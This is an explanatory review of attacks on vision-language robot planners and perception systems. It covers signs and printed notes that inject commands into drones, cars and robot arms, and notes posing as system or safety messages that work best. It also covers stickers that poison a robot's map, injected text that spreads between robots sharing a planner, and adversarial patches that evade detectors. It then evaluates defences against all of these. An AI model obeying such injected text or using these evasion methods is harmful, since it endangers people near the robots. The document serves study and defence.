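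Suppose an operator tells a drone to land on an empty roof, and somebody has painted words on a crowded one. The operator's words enter through *f*ₜ and the painted words through *f*ᵥ. The model has learned to relate pictures to language, so it can represent the meaning of the painted words as well as their shapes. *f*ₗ then produces an answer from one combined input, which does not mark which words came from a person entitled to give orders. Training can make a model give its prompt more weight than words in a picture, but the software does not enforce this learned tendency.

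### Signs for drones and cars

Burbano and colleagues tested this weakness on three tasks. In an emergency landing, the attacker wanted a drone to choose a crowded roof over an empty one. In a driving task based on a system called DriveLM, the attacker wanted a car that had stopped for pedestrians to drive on or turn. In the third, the attacker wanted a police drone looking for a particular patrol car to follow an ordinary car instead.

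The attack program has one language model propose short phrases and tests each one on the target vision-language model (VLM). It then searches for the combination of wording and appearance that works on the most images. The attacker has to know the robot's prompt and be able to query the same VLM, but doesn't need the model's parameters.

The table shows how often GPT-4o and a smaller model, InternVL2.5, gave the answer the attacker wanted on images that the program had not used in its search.

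| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Finding the patrol car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

InternVL2.5 often gave the wrong answer in the driving task even when no sign was present, so adding the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable to signs on new images because it is better at reading. If so, improving a robot's ability to read could make this attack easier.

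A sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. On the landing images used in the search, well-chosen words in plain lettering fooled GPT-4o 26% of the time, compared with 6% for poorly chosen words with an optimised appearance. Combining well-chosen words with an optimised appearance raised the rate to 73%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in examples from the driving task, so passers-by may not understand a sign that the robot can read.

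In a physical trial, the researchers placed printed signs in front of a small robotic car with another vehicle blocking its way. They gave the models photographs from the car's camera, for which the correct output was "stop". Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly output a command to proceed in 4% of cases. This rose to 88% with a sign on the other vehicle and 93% with a sign beside it. For InternVL2.5, the rate rose from 17% without a sign to 54% with a sign on the vehicle and 42% with one beside it.

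These results are model-level because the researchers scored the commands, not the car's movements. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to think moving was safe. A separate lidar-based emergency brake could still have stopped the car, since the obstacle was solid and in plain view.

One of the drone tests covered a whole system, in simulation. The drone always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but flew to the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when there was one. The paper's introduction gives a best success rate of 95.5%, but the highest figure in its results tables is 92.5%.

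### A false label in the robot's map

The words on the decoy patrol car were a false label rather than a command to the drone. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) followed this kind of error through a household robot's whole task of finding an object, picking it up, carrying it to another place and putting it down.

The researchers used the HomeRobot software in a simulated home. HomeRobot's standard detector doesn't respond to written words, so they added CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase and often classifies an object by the label stuck to it. The attack therefore exploited a weakness that they had added to imitate other robots that rely on models like CLIP. They had also confirmed the weakness in EmbCLIP, an existing navigation program.

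In the modified robot, CLIP scored how well each detected object matched the name of the target object. Real targets scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25, so the researchers set the threshold for a match at 0.28. A sticker bearing the target's name could score as high as the target itself, so a threshold high enough to exclude the sticker would also have excluded the target.

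The robot then stored the label in a three-dimensional map of the home. In several runs, it detected the sticker early, explored elsewhere for several seconds, then returned to pick up whatever stood at the stored position without checking the label again. Iranmanesh and Liu compare this to poisoning a computer's cache, where one false entry affects every later step that relies on it.

The attack succeeded in 40 of 59 runs, or 67.8%. In 37 of these, the robot picked up the sticker. In the other three, it picked up a knife because the sticker was visible behind the knife in the same part of the image. In seven runs, the robot completed the task by delivering the wrong item. The simulator attaches an object to the gripper without modelling contact, so the study doesn't show that a real robot could lift a sticker off a table.

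The 59 runs were the only ones out of 1,199 in which the robot, without a sticker, completed every step before the final placement. Using only these runs made it possible to attribute any change to the sticker, but having so few also means that the robot was unreliable to begin with. The researchers describe the viewing conditions as uncontrolled, yet they chose sticker positions that favoured the attack.

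### Notes beside the baskets

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested vision-language models that plan the movements of a robot arm. They photographed a real table with coloured baskets, plastic fruit and vegetables, and a printed note. They gave each photograph to a model with an order, such as to put a fruit in the blue basket, and recorded which item and basket the model chose, without having a robot carry out the order.

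The 20 misleading notes were of four types. The table shows how often each type produced the plan the attacker wanted, averaged over three versions of the operator's order.

| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label for a basket or area | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Claim to be a system, operator or safety message | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
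| Contradiction of the operator's order | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
| All notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

A friendly note unrelated to the task never changed the plan, so the effect came from the notes' content. The most detailed order made two of the models more vulnerable. Gemini followed 41.2% of the notes when the operator spelled out the rule for sorting everything, compared with 21.3% when the operator named only a fruit and a basket. Notes with a new sorting rule worked only when the operator had already stated a rule they could replace.

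The study covered 5,670 trials, but the researchers ran each combination of model, photograph and order ten times on settings that left little randomness, so the evidence effectively comes from 20 notes in three arrangements of the table.

In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that Qwen resisted mainly because it paid less attention to text, and might therefore fail if a note were easier to see. Their counts only partly support this. Qwen's explanations mentioned the note in about 24% of trials, compared with 35% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini. When its explanation mentioned the note, Qwen followed the note about 21% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o and 58% for Gemini. If Qwen had followed the notes it mentioned as often as GPT-4o did, its overall rate would have been about 19% instead of 5%. If the explanations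 are a fair guide to what affected the plans, most of Qwen's advantage over GPT-4o therefore came from rejecting notes it had read.

### From one robot to its teammates

A warehouse or a home may have several robots that share one planner. In Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi's *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose actions for one to three robots that put away or sliced food in a simulated kitchen. The software couldn't recognise written text, so the researchers simulated a sign by adding its words to the list of things a robot had observed.

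The harmful goal in most runs was to break a mug and an egg. A single robot carried out 20% of these actions when a plain instruction appeared among its observations and 50% when the same instruction appeared in its task description, so the model treated the two sources somewhat differently. With three more persuasive wordings, the difference nearly disappeared. The robot carried out 50% to 70% of the harmful actions when the text was in its observations and 50% to 60% when it was in the task description.

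Longer sequences were harder to induce. When the harmful goal took four connected steps, the same three wordings in the robot's observations led it to complete only 15% of them on average, compared with 63% for the two breakages. A false report that an appliance had failed caused denial of service. In ten runs, the robot completed none of its real task and rarely did anything else useful.

With two robots, adding text to one robot's observations could also change what the other did. The planner used a single prompt for both robots and listed the first robot's observations before the second's. When the researchers altered only the first robot's observations, the second robot carried out harmful actions in all five runs, but when they altered only the second's, the first never did. They attribute this difference to the order of the prompt, because the model chose the first robot's action before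 the second's.

In 13 of 30 runs, a team of two or three robots achieved the harmful goal and also finished its real task. An operator who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would not have noticed the attack.

The researchers then gave each robot its own call to the model. The second robot took part in the attack in none of five runs, down from three of five with a shared call. That comparison is too small to be convincing alone, since a difference this large would arise by chance about 17% of the time. Including the five earlier runs with a shared call changes the comparison to eight of ten against none of five, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Separate calls did not protect the first robot, which still followed the text in its own observations.

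### What the studies assumed about reading

The success rates in these four studies are not comparable, because the text reached the models in different ways.

| Study | How the text reached the model | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues | The VLM read signs, which were digital in most tests and printed on paper in one | The model's answer or, in one simulation, where the drone landed |
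| Samarakoon and colleagues | The VLM read a printed note in photographs of a real table | The model's plan |
| Iranmanesh and Liu | An added CLIP model responded to stickers in a simulated home | What the simulated robot picked up |
| Nagaraja and colleagues | The researchers inserted the text into the robot's observations | What the simulated robots did |

None of these studies measured a real robot moving in response to text around it. Nagaraja and colleagues call their rates an upper bound because real text recognition makes mistakes. That is reasonable for a single attempt to read a sign, but a robot that stores signs in memory, as some cars do, may get many chances to read one, so recognition errors may protect it less than expected. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

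### Images that disrupt robots without words

An attacker can disrupt a vision-language-action model (VLA), which outputs movements directly, by making computed changes to the image, much as printed patterns on clothing disrupt a detector. These changes need not include readable text. A passer-by could carry out such an attack only if it changes the scene rather than just the digital image.

In *ANNIE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed only the digital image. Their attacker has already compromised the robot's camera, its memory or its connection to a remote server, and slightly alters the pixels of each frame. The attacker aims to make the robot dangerous, which the team distinguishes from making it fail. They use an international standard for robots that work near people to define three kinds of violation: bringing a hazardous tool too close to a person, moving too fast, and hitting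 a forbidden object.

The team tested the attacks on two small models in nine simulated tasks. The success rates for individual tasks average 72%, 52% and 50% for these three violations, but the paper's introduction gives 52%, 67% and 50% and doesn't explain the difference. The attacks needed full access to the model. When the team computed the changes on a substitute for one of the models, the success rate fell from 50% to 10%.

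The team also tested a real robot arm that held a knife and was instructed to cut an apple. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm pointed towards a nearby person and approached them. But the team altered earlier recordings and replayed the resulting sequences on the robot, so the model was not reacting to live camera input. With ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 12% to 74%. The team reports no comparison runs with unaltered recordings.

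The attack in Wang, Han and colleagues' *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) is closer to a staged scene. Earlier patch attacks were designed for an attacker who could see a robot's entire task in advance. Here the attacker sees only the beginning, computes one patch from it and leaves that patch in place for the rest of the task. The attacker still needs access to the model's internal data, including which parts of the image it weights most heavily.

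In simulation, the attack succeeded in 72% to 90% of runs, depending on the type of task, when given the first 40 frames. The best earlier method succeeded in 53% to 62% with the same frames. The longest tasks allowed up to 520 steps, so frames from the start were enough to disrupt much of what followed. An attack counted as successful if the robot failed its task, even if the failure was harmless.

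The threat model describes a patch placed in the robot's surroundings, but the method superimposes it on the camera frames. A printed patch would look different as the light changed, and the robot's arm might block it. The team reports that the method also reduced task success on physical robots.

Iranmanesh and Liu mention two other attacks on VLAs. Tex3D changes the scene by altering the surface texture of three-dimensional objects, and it caused failure rates of up to 96.7%. FreezeVLA leaves a robot persistently unresponsive, a form of denial of service. Iranmanesh and Liu describe FreezeVLA only briefly and don't specify whether it changes the scene or only the digital image, so their description isn't evidence that a printed object could freeze a robot.

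### Filtering, marking and checking text

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three simple defences against their notes. They told the model to ignore written instructions in the scene, asked the same model in a separate call whether the plan followed the operator's order, or used text recognition to find and cover all writing in the image before the model received it.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
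|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Separate check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering all text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Covering text worked in all 5,400 trials, but the conditions were easy. Each note was printed and lay in a standard position under the camera. No note was designed to evade the filter while remaining readable to the VLM. An attacker who knew about the filter could try unusual lettering or another language. The task also required no reading, so the trials could not show whether the filter removes useful text.

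Telling the model to ignore text is a simple way of marking observations as data. This nearly eliminated the problem for Gemini, but GPT-4o still followed two of the notes every time when the operator's order included the sorting rule. Labels help only to the extent that the model has learned to follow them, so they should not be relied on alone. In the kitchen experiment, the prompt already listed the task and the observations separately, and persuasive text still worked in either section.

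With authentication, a robot would accept instructions only from approved people or signs. Burbano and colleagues think this can work in a household, where the robot has a short list of people to obey, but not on a public street or in a disaster area. Anyone could photograph and copy a sign that carries a digital signature, so the sign would have to include a place and a time, as a signed radio message must.

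Burbano and colleagues therefore argue that a robot should judge whether an instruction is appropriate given its surroundings and mission. The separate check of the plan does this only in part, since it catches orders that conflict with the task, but an attacker can write an order that appears to serve the task.

Nagaraja and colleagues found evidence of this problem after giving each robot its own call to the language model. They tried to make the second robot join the attack through the information it still shared with the first. Eleven wordings failed to make it carry out a harmful action. A twelfth, which presented the harmful action as a way to protect the robot's own task, worked in one run out of five, after the robot had finished its work. In four of the five runs, the false warning in that wording appeared in the robot's explanations for its normal actions. The researchers suggest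 stopping each robot as soon as its task is complete, which would remove the opportunity the attack used.

For robots with maps, Iranmanesh and Liu propose confirming an object's label from several viewpoints before storing it, distrusting labels for objects with printed text on them, and reclassifying an object just before picking it up. They didn't test these measures. Reclassifying the object might achieve little, because the sticker was usually still visible when the robot reached for the object, and the same model would probably repeat its mistake. Distrusting labels for objects with printed text would address the cause more directly, but many household objects, such as food packets and medicine bottles, have legitimate printed text.

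### Why a robot shouldn't ignore all text

Ignoring all text would protect a robot from written commands, but the robot would also miss notices about wet floors, broken lifts and closed roads. Its sensors often can't detect these conditions directly. A camera may not pick up clear water on a shiny floor, and lidar can't detect that a lift is out of order. Burbano and colleagues also point to videos of self-driving cars struggling with road workers who hold up signs.

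One solution is to treat text as evidence about the world instead of as an order. Suppose 2% of the floors in a building are wet, and a warning sign stands on 80% of the wet floors and 1% of the dry ones. When the robot reads a sign, the probability of a wet floor rises from 2% to about 62%, so it should slow down. If pranksters put signs on 5% of the dry floors, that probability falls to about 25%, which may still justify slowing down. A robot that covers all text would continue at full speed in both cases.

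A designer could also let text make a robot more careful but never less careful. A robot would slow down for a wet-floor sign, but a drone would not land on a roof marked safe if its camera showed people standing there. This rule would have blocked the landing and driving attacks in *CHAI*. Like the rule to obey any plausible signal to stop, it would not prevent denial of service.

False warnings were also among the most effective notes on the sorting table. One that posed as a safety rule worked every time under some conditions, and most of Gemini's remaining failures after the separate check involved notes of this kind. The models avoided the basket that the note warned about and put the fruit in a different one, which the operator had not authorised. Under the more-careful-only rule, a robot could leave the fruit where it was and ask the operator, so the false warning would delay the robot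 but not make it put anything in the wrong basket.

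## Defences that check what the sensors report

Covering up text can stop written commands, but robots also need protection from patterns, projections and deceptive shapes. Most defences against these add a check between the sensors and the planner. Wei and colleagues sort the defences by whether they act before the vision model receives the image, inside the model, or on its output.

A check can also do harm by rejecting something real or by taking time while the robot is still moving. It also has to withstand adaptive attackers, who know how it works and design their attacks to defeat both it and the detector. Older attacks alone are an easy test, because they weren't designed to defeat the defence.

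### Training on attacks

Adversarial training changes the vision model itself. A program computes an attack on the current model, gives the model the attacked image with the correct label, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. It then computes a new attack on the adjusted model and repeats the process. In symbols, it looks for

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* of *L*( *f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y* ) ]

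where *θ* is the model's parameters, *x* a training image, *y* the correct output and *δ* the attacker's change to the image. *L* is the loss, which is large when the model *f* is wrong, and E is the average over the training images. The inner part finds the most harmful change the attacker could make, and the outer part finds the parameters that limit the damage.

Training on altered data changes only the model's parameters, so it adds no delay on the road. However, training takes longer, and accuracy on ordinary scenes can fall. It fell slightly for the pedestrian forecasting model trained on altered paths, but not for the lidar detector retrained with random shapes on car roofs.

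Training protects only against the kinds of change that the program tried. A model trained on small stickers may still fail on patterned trousers. Training also can't recover information that isn't in the image, such as the outline of a person inside a box.

### Finding a patch and covering it

Another defence filters the image before it reaches the detector. The filter looks for a region that resembles an adversarial patch, then blacks it out or smooths it. If the patch is on a pedestrian's chest, the detector can still use the head and legs.

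For years, researchers tested these filters with different patches and settings, so nobody could compare the results. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences under the same conditions, with 11 detectors and 94 types of patch. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision for people was 30.7%. The table shows the average score with each of nine defences, and the score for the worst combination of detector and attack.

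| Defence | What it looks for | Average | Worst case | Against adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Regions unlike normal images | 76.5% | 55.8% | Weaker than DIFFender |
| PAD | Regions that don't fit their surroundings | 76.1% | 41.0% | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | Patches like those it trained on | 75.9% | 46.9% | Vulnerable |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels | 71.6% | 29.6% | Vulnerable |
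| Adyolo | Patches like those it trained on | 63.1% | 26.6% | Vulnerable |
| SAC | Patches like those it trained on | 60.9% | 20.6% | Easily bypassed |
| Jedi | Unusually disordered pixels | 58.9% | 19.0% | Relatively robust |
| Zmask | Regions that overactivate the network | 56.7% | 6.4% | Relatively robust |
| DIFFender | Regions unlike normal images | 56.2% | 12.0% | Relatively robust |

None of the nine defences combines a high score, resistance to adaptive attackers and practical speed. Jedi, Zmask and DIFFender resist adaptive attackers fairly well but have the three lowest average scores. PAD scores well and also resists these attackers, but it takes about 30 seconds per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres in that time. NutNet has the best average score and is among the fastest, but it is easier to attack.

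The reasons for this resistance also differ. Jedi and Zmask look for properties that a patch needs to work, so an attacker who removes those properties also weakens the patch. PAD is resistant mainly because it is complex, and DIFFender mainly because it is random, which makes it hard to calculate how to change the patch. This protection is weaker because an attacker may find a way around that difficulty. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in the title of a 2018 paper that such obstacles "give a false sense of security".

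Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 types of printed patch at various distances, angles and light levels. Most defences that had worked on digital images worked on these photographs too, but PAD performed worse than several others because it often misidentified people as patches and covered them. A filter that hides a pedestrian from a robot has the same effect as a successful attack, and this could happen to someone who is just wearing an unusual coat.

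Patches that look like ordinary pictures are harder to filter out. NAPGuard raised average precision by 43 percentage points against one conspicuous type of patch, but by only 3 and 8 points against two natural-looking types. However, the natural-looking patches were weaker attacks. Detectors without a defence still scored 71% and 73% against them, so a filter had less to recover.

More varied training data helped, but unevenly. The researchers retrained three of the filters on their own large collection of patches, then tested them on two clothing patterns excluded from that collection.

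| Defence | Familiar patches, after retraining | Cloak pattern, before and after | T-shirt pattern, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 73.9% | 4.2% → 71.3% | 34.3% → 64.5% |
| Adyolo | 74.2% | 18.3% → 22.4% | 8.2% → 37.5% |
| NAPGuard | 85.6% | 52.2% → 73.2% | 50.2% → 70.9% |

Adyolo, which uses adversarial training, did about as well as SAC on familiar patches but much worse on both unfamiliar ones. A good score on familiar patches is therefore a poor guide to how a filter will handle unfamiliar ones.

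### A guarantee within limits

All nine of these defences are empirical, meaning they have been shown to work in tests. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for certain images, no patch up to a given size can change the model's output, whatever the patch's pattern or position. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) provides this guarantee for image classifiers by covering parts of the image and comparing the resulting labels.

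Suppose a picture of a stop sign is a single row of ten pixels, with a patch up to two pixels wide somewhere on it. The defence uses three masks, which cover pixels 1–4, 4–7 and 7–10. Neighbouring masks overlap by one pixel, so every possible patch lies completely under at least one mask. In general, masks must be at least *p* + *s* − 1 pixels wide, where *p* is the width of the largest expected patch and *s* is the distance from the start of one mask to the start of the next. In this example, the minimum is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 pixels.

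Suppose the patch is on pixels 5 and 6 and makes the classifier answer "speed limit".

| Round | Pixels covered | Patch visible? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | Yes | Speed limit |
| 1 | 4–7 | No | Stop |
| 1 | 7–10 | Yes | Speed limit |
| 2 | 4–7 and 1–4 | No | Stop |
| 2 | 4–7 and 4–7 | No | Stop |
| 2 | 4–7 and 7–10 | No | Stop |

If all the labels in the first round agreed, the defence would accept that label. Here two masks give the same wrong label and one gives "stop", so the defence tests "stop", the minority label. It keeps the mask that produced "stop" and adds each of the three masks in turn. The label stays the same every time, so the defence outputs "stop".

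An adaptive attacker might instead design the patch to produce "speed limit" only when pixels 1–4 are covered. That makes "speed limit" the minority label, so the defence tests it by keeping pixels 1–4 covered and adding the other masks. When the mask over pixels 4–7 hides the patch, the label changes to "stop", so the defence discards "speed limit". No minority label remains, so the defence outputs the correct majority label, "stop".

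The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If it does, a wrong label can never be unanimous in either round, because at least one mask hides the patch. If the correct label is in the minority, it always passes the second round.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the best version of PatchCleanser correctly labelled 83.9% of images without a patch, compared with 84.8% for the same classifier without the defence. For 62.1% of images, it was provably correct against any single square patch covering up to 2% of the picture. An attacker who tailors the attack to the defence can't lower that figure with a patch within those limits.

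The delay depends on the number of masks. The most accurate setting took 672 milliseconds per image, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 9 metres. A faster setting took 79 milliseconds, or about 1 metre of travel, but lowered the guaranteed share to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some video frames or running the masked images in parallel on several processors. *PatchCURE* (2023) also aims to reduce the amount of computation.

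The assumptions are restrictive for a robot. In a test on 500 images, the guarantee held for 63.2% of them against one patch covering 2% of the image, but for 45.8% against two patches each half that size. The guarantee fails if the patch is larger than the defender expected. A patterned shirt and trousers cover most of the wearer's body, so a mask large enough to hide the pattern would also hide the person.

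PatchCleanser also gives each picture only one label, but a street scene contains many objects. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to images with several labels. Zheng and colleagues tested two certified defences for detectors, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, against one type of patch. The defences raised YOLOv3's average precision from 32% to about 69%, compared with 87% for NutNet. A certified defence can therefore perform worse against known patches, though it gives a limited guarantee against unknown ones.

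An earlier defence, Minority Reports, also uses masks, but when the labels disagree it raises an alarm instead of recovering the correct label. This lets it guarantee detection for a larger share of images, up to 74.3%. But an attacker can keep triggering the alarm, so a driverless car that stopped at every alarm would be open to denial of service.

### Agreement between sensors

A robot can check its camera against its other sensors instead of looking for signs of an attack in the camera image. It compares what each sensor detected at a given place and uses a rule to settle any disagreement.

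The rule for combining the sensors' reports matters as much as the number of sensors. Suppose a robot has a camera, lidar and radar, and each independently misses a real person 2% of the time and reports one who isn't there 1% of the time (these numbers are made up). The table shows how often the robot would be wrong under three rules. In the last two columns, an attacker always fools the camera, first with a projected figure and then with a patterned shirt.

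| Sensors needed to report a person | Misses a real person | Reports a false person | Reports the projected figure | Misses the person in the shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.0008% | 3.0% | 100% | 0.04% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.03% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| All three | 5.9% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 100% |

The two-of-three rule avoids the worst result in both attacks, but the shirt still makes the robot about 33 times as likely to miss a person. The table's figures are also calculated as if the sensors fail independently, but fusion attacks use one object to fool both camera and lidar. Comparing detections the robot already has takes little computing.

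A robot with only cameras can compare their overlapping views. *AD²* proposes training a classifier to find inconsistencies between overlapping cameras and between successive frames. This should work best against interference with a single camera. It should work less well against a printed pattern, which is a real part of the scene, so neighbouring cameras record it in the same place and from nearly the same angle.

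Lidar offers a physical check of its own. A solid object blocks laser pulses, so it leaves a shadow on the ground behind it where the sensor records no points. The length of the shadow is

*S* = *d* × *h* / (*H* − *h*)

where *d* is the distance to the object, *h* its height and *H* the height of the sensor. With a sensor 1.8 metres above the ground, a 1-metre cone at 10 metres leaves a shadow 12.5 metres long.

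If the software reports a solid object that has no shadow, the lidar points may be false. If there is a shadow but no reported object, the detector may have missed something. The second check is more useful against staged scenes, because it could reveal an object whose shape fools the detector. But the shadow wouldn't identify the object, since a person hiding under a cardboard box leaves the same shadow as an empty box.

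### Objects that don't move like their label

A detector may label a life-size photograph of a person on the back of a bus as a pedestrian, but the photograph moves like a bus. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes PercepGuard, a defence that checks for such mismatches. It takes the position, height and width of the detector's box around each object in successive frames. A small network uses only these numbers to predict whether the object is a car, a pedestrian or something else. If the prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

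The researchers tested it on attacks that made a detector label a car as a person, which could make the vehicle behind brake hard on a motorway. An ordinary attacker minimises

size of the change + *a* × (failure to fool the detector)

while an adaptive attacker adds a third term:

size of the change + *a* × (failure to fool the detector) + *b* × (failure to fool PercepGuard)

The numbers *a* and *b* set how much each goal counts. The table shows the share of successful misclassifications that PercepGuard detected.

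| Size of patch | Ordinary attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Medium | 100% | 90.3% |
| Large | 100% | 85.7% |

Adaptive attackers did better with large patches because they could change the shape of the bounding box as well as the label. When one car follows another at a steady speed, the car ahead stays in the same part of the image, as a person would in front of a parked car. Making its box tall and narrow may then be enough to pass it off as a person. The team countered this by giving PercepGuard the following car's speed and its speed relative to the object ahead, since a person on foot couldn't stay just ahead of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour. With this information, PercepGuard detected 99.4% of adaptive attacks with large patches in a simulator.

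In road tests, the team displayed images on a monitor fixed to the back of a moving vehicle or projected them onto the vehicle itself. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. It missed two in which both vehicles were moving at only 2 miles per hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. Delivery robots mostly move at walking pace among things moving at similar speeds, so this kind of check would probably work less well for them.

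PercepGuard needs about five frames, which the researchers put at 0.17 seconds for a camera recording 30 frames a second. But their test videos ran at five frames a second, so five frames covered about a second of movement. In 0.17 seconds there is much less movement to classify, so the practical delay may be closer to a second.

False alarms are a bigger problem. In real driving videos without attacks, PercepGuard raised an alarm for up to 5% of objects. A busy street may contain a hundred objects, so a car can't brake for every alarm. If one object in 100,000 were part of an attack and PercepGuard detected 99% of attacks, only about one alarm in 5,000 would be genuine.

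Tests by other teams were less favourable. In *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), PercepGuard had an F1 score of 0.78 on 147 sequences, compared with 0.81 to 0.83 for the paper's own defence. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 scenes in which an attack shifted bounding boxes slightly to produce a false trajectory forecast. PercepGuard wasn't designed to detect such attacks, because they leave the object's label correct.

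Some of the same researchers later described another defence in *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024), which reports that adaptive attackers need changes 30 times as strong as those in earlier attacks on trackers. However, *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an attack on drones that follow a target. It divides defences that check consistency over space and time into three classes and claims that its attack can bypass each one.

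Checking for consistency over time is most useful against attacks that flicker or make an object move implausibly. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) compares the objects that lidar software detects with those it should detect given their earlier motion. It leaves attacks lasting several frames to future work, and a placed object appears in every frame for as long as it is in the robot's view.

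### Unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is more general than the defences described so far, which look for a particular kind of inconsistency. It scores each input by how much it differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest score is the model's lack of confidence. Other methods compare activity inside the network with the activity that normal images produce.

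In principle, this could catch tricks that nobody has thought of yet. But a deceptive scene can resemble the model's normal inputs. Man and colleagues tested NIC, which checks activity inside an image classifier. It failed to detect attacks that covered a car with ordinary photographs of people, because a photograph of a person is a normal input. The cardboard box that hid two Marines might not trigger an alarm either, since boxes are common objects. The box was odd because it moved, and a method that scores single frames would miss the movement.

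Man and colleagues also tested SCEME, which checks whether an object fits the rest of the scene. It did much better than NIC, but its accuracy varied with the number of other objects in view. It also examines only one frame at a time, so it can't distinguish a pedestrian crossing in front of a stationary car from a misclassified vehicle ahead of a moving one.

Harmless people may also trigger alarms, just as kneeling solar workers often failed their company's quality filter for training data. A robot that ignored whatever triggered an alarm would be most likely to ignore people already underrepresented in its training data. Slowing down would be safer, but then anyone in a strange enough costume could slow the robot.

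### Looking again from somewhere else

A robot can also move and look again. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) applies this idea to adversarial patches, using feedback from earlier views. In general, the robot keeps a running estimate of what an object is, chooses a new viewpoint and updates the estimate with the next image.

Physical tests by Zheng and colleagues suggest why this might help. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of directly in front of the patch, with average precision 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. The patches were also less effective at greater distances.

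A robot may not have enough room to reach a better angle. To view a person 6 metres ahead from 30 degrees to the side, it would have to travel about 3.5 metres sideways. That takes more than two seconds at 1.5 metres per second, and a car in a traffic lane or a robot on a narrow pavement may not have the space. A drone has an advantage because it can usually move in any direction.

An adaptive attacker can prepare for the robot's movement by computing a pattern that works from many angles, as makers of adversarial clothing already do. Moving also takes time, so a person who repeatedly makes a robot reposition itself delays it even if it eventually identifies everything correctly.

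### From an alarm to a change of speed

An alarm protects a robot only if it leads to a better action. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) describes an attack on Hudson, a driving agent that uses a language model. After three normal frames, the attacker changed the label of the vehicle ahead to "stop sign". Ordinary driving software would have stopped the car and risked a collision from behind, but Hudson detected the inconsistency and kept its speed. The same response could be dangerous if the new label were "pedestrian", because a person can step out from behind a vehicle.

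Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, measured how much a robot benefits from acting on alarms. Their robot estimates its position by matching its camera image to stored pictures of known places. An attack makes it match the image to the wrong picture.

The researchers divided a route into zones and gave the robot two speeds. In each zone, each image had a 10% chance of being attacked at one speed and a 70% chance at the other, but the robot did not know which speed was safer. After ten alarms, it tried each speed for ten images and kept the one that produced fewer alarms. The researchers simulated the alarms at chosen error rates and repeated the experiment 100 times on each of two recorded routes, one through an office and one across a campus.

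A detector that caught 75% of attacks and raised false alarms on 25% of normal images roughly halved the average position error. In the office, the error fell from 0.83 to 0.42 metres with one matching method and from 1.35 to 0.69 metres with another. A detector with both rates at 50% barely changed the average error.

A mediocre detector can be enough for the robot to choose the safer speed. With the 75% detector, the robot can expect an alarm on 30% of images at the safer speed (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25) and on 60% at the other speed. Over ten images, that is about three alarms against six, so it usually chooses correctly. With the 50% detector, it can expect five alarms at either speed, so the alarms don't help it choose.

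The same detector would be a nuisance where there are no attacks. With a false alarm rate of 25%, it would raise an alarm on about one image in four, so the robot would keep changing speed to investigate threats that don't exist.

The largest errors hardly changed. In the office, the maximum error with the first matching method was 34.67 metres, both without a detector and with one that caught 95% of attacks. A single error of that size could send a robot through the wrong door, so the robot isn't safe even if the average error is halved.

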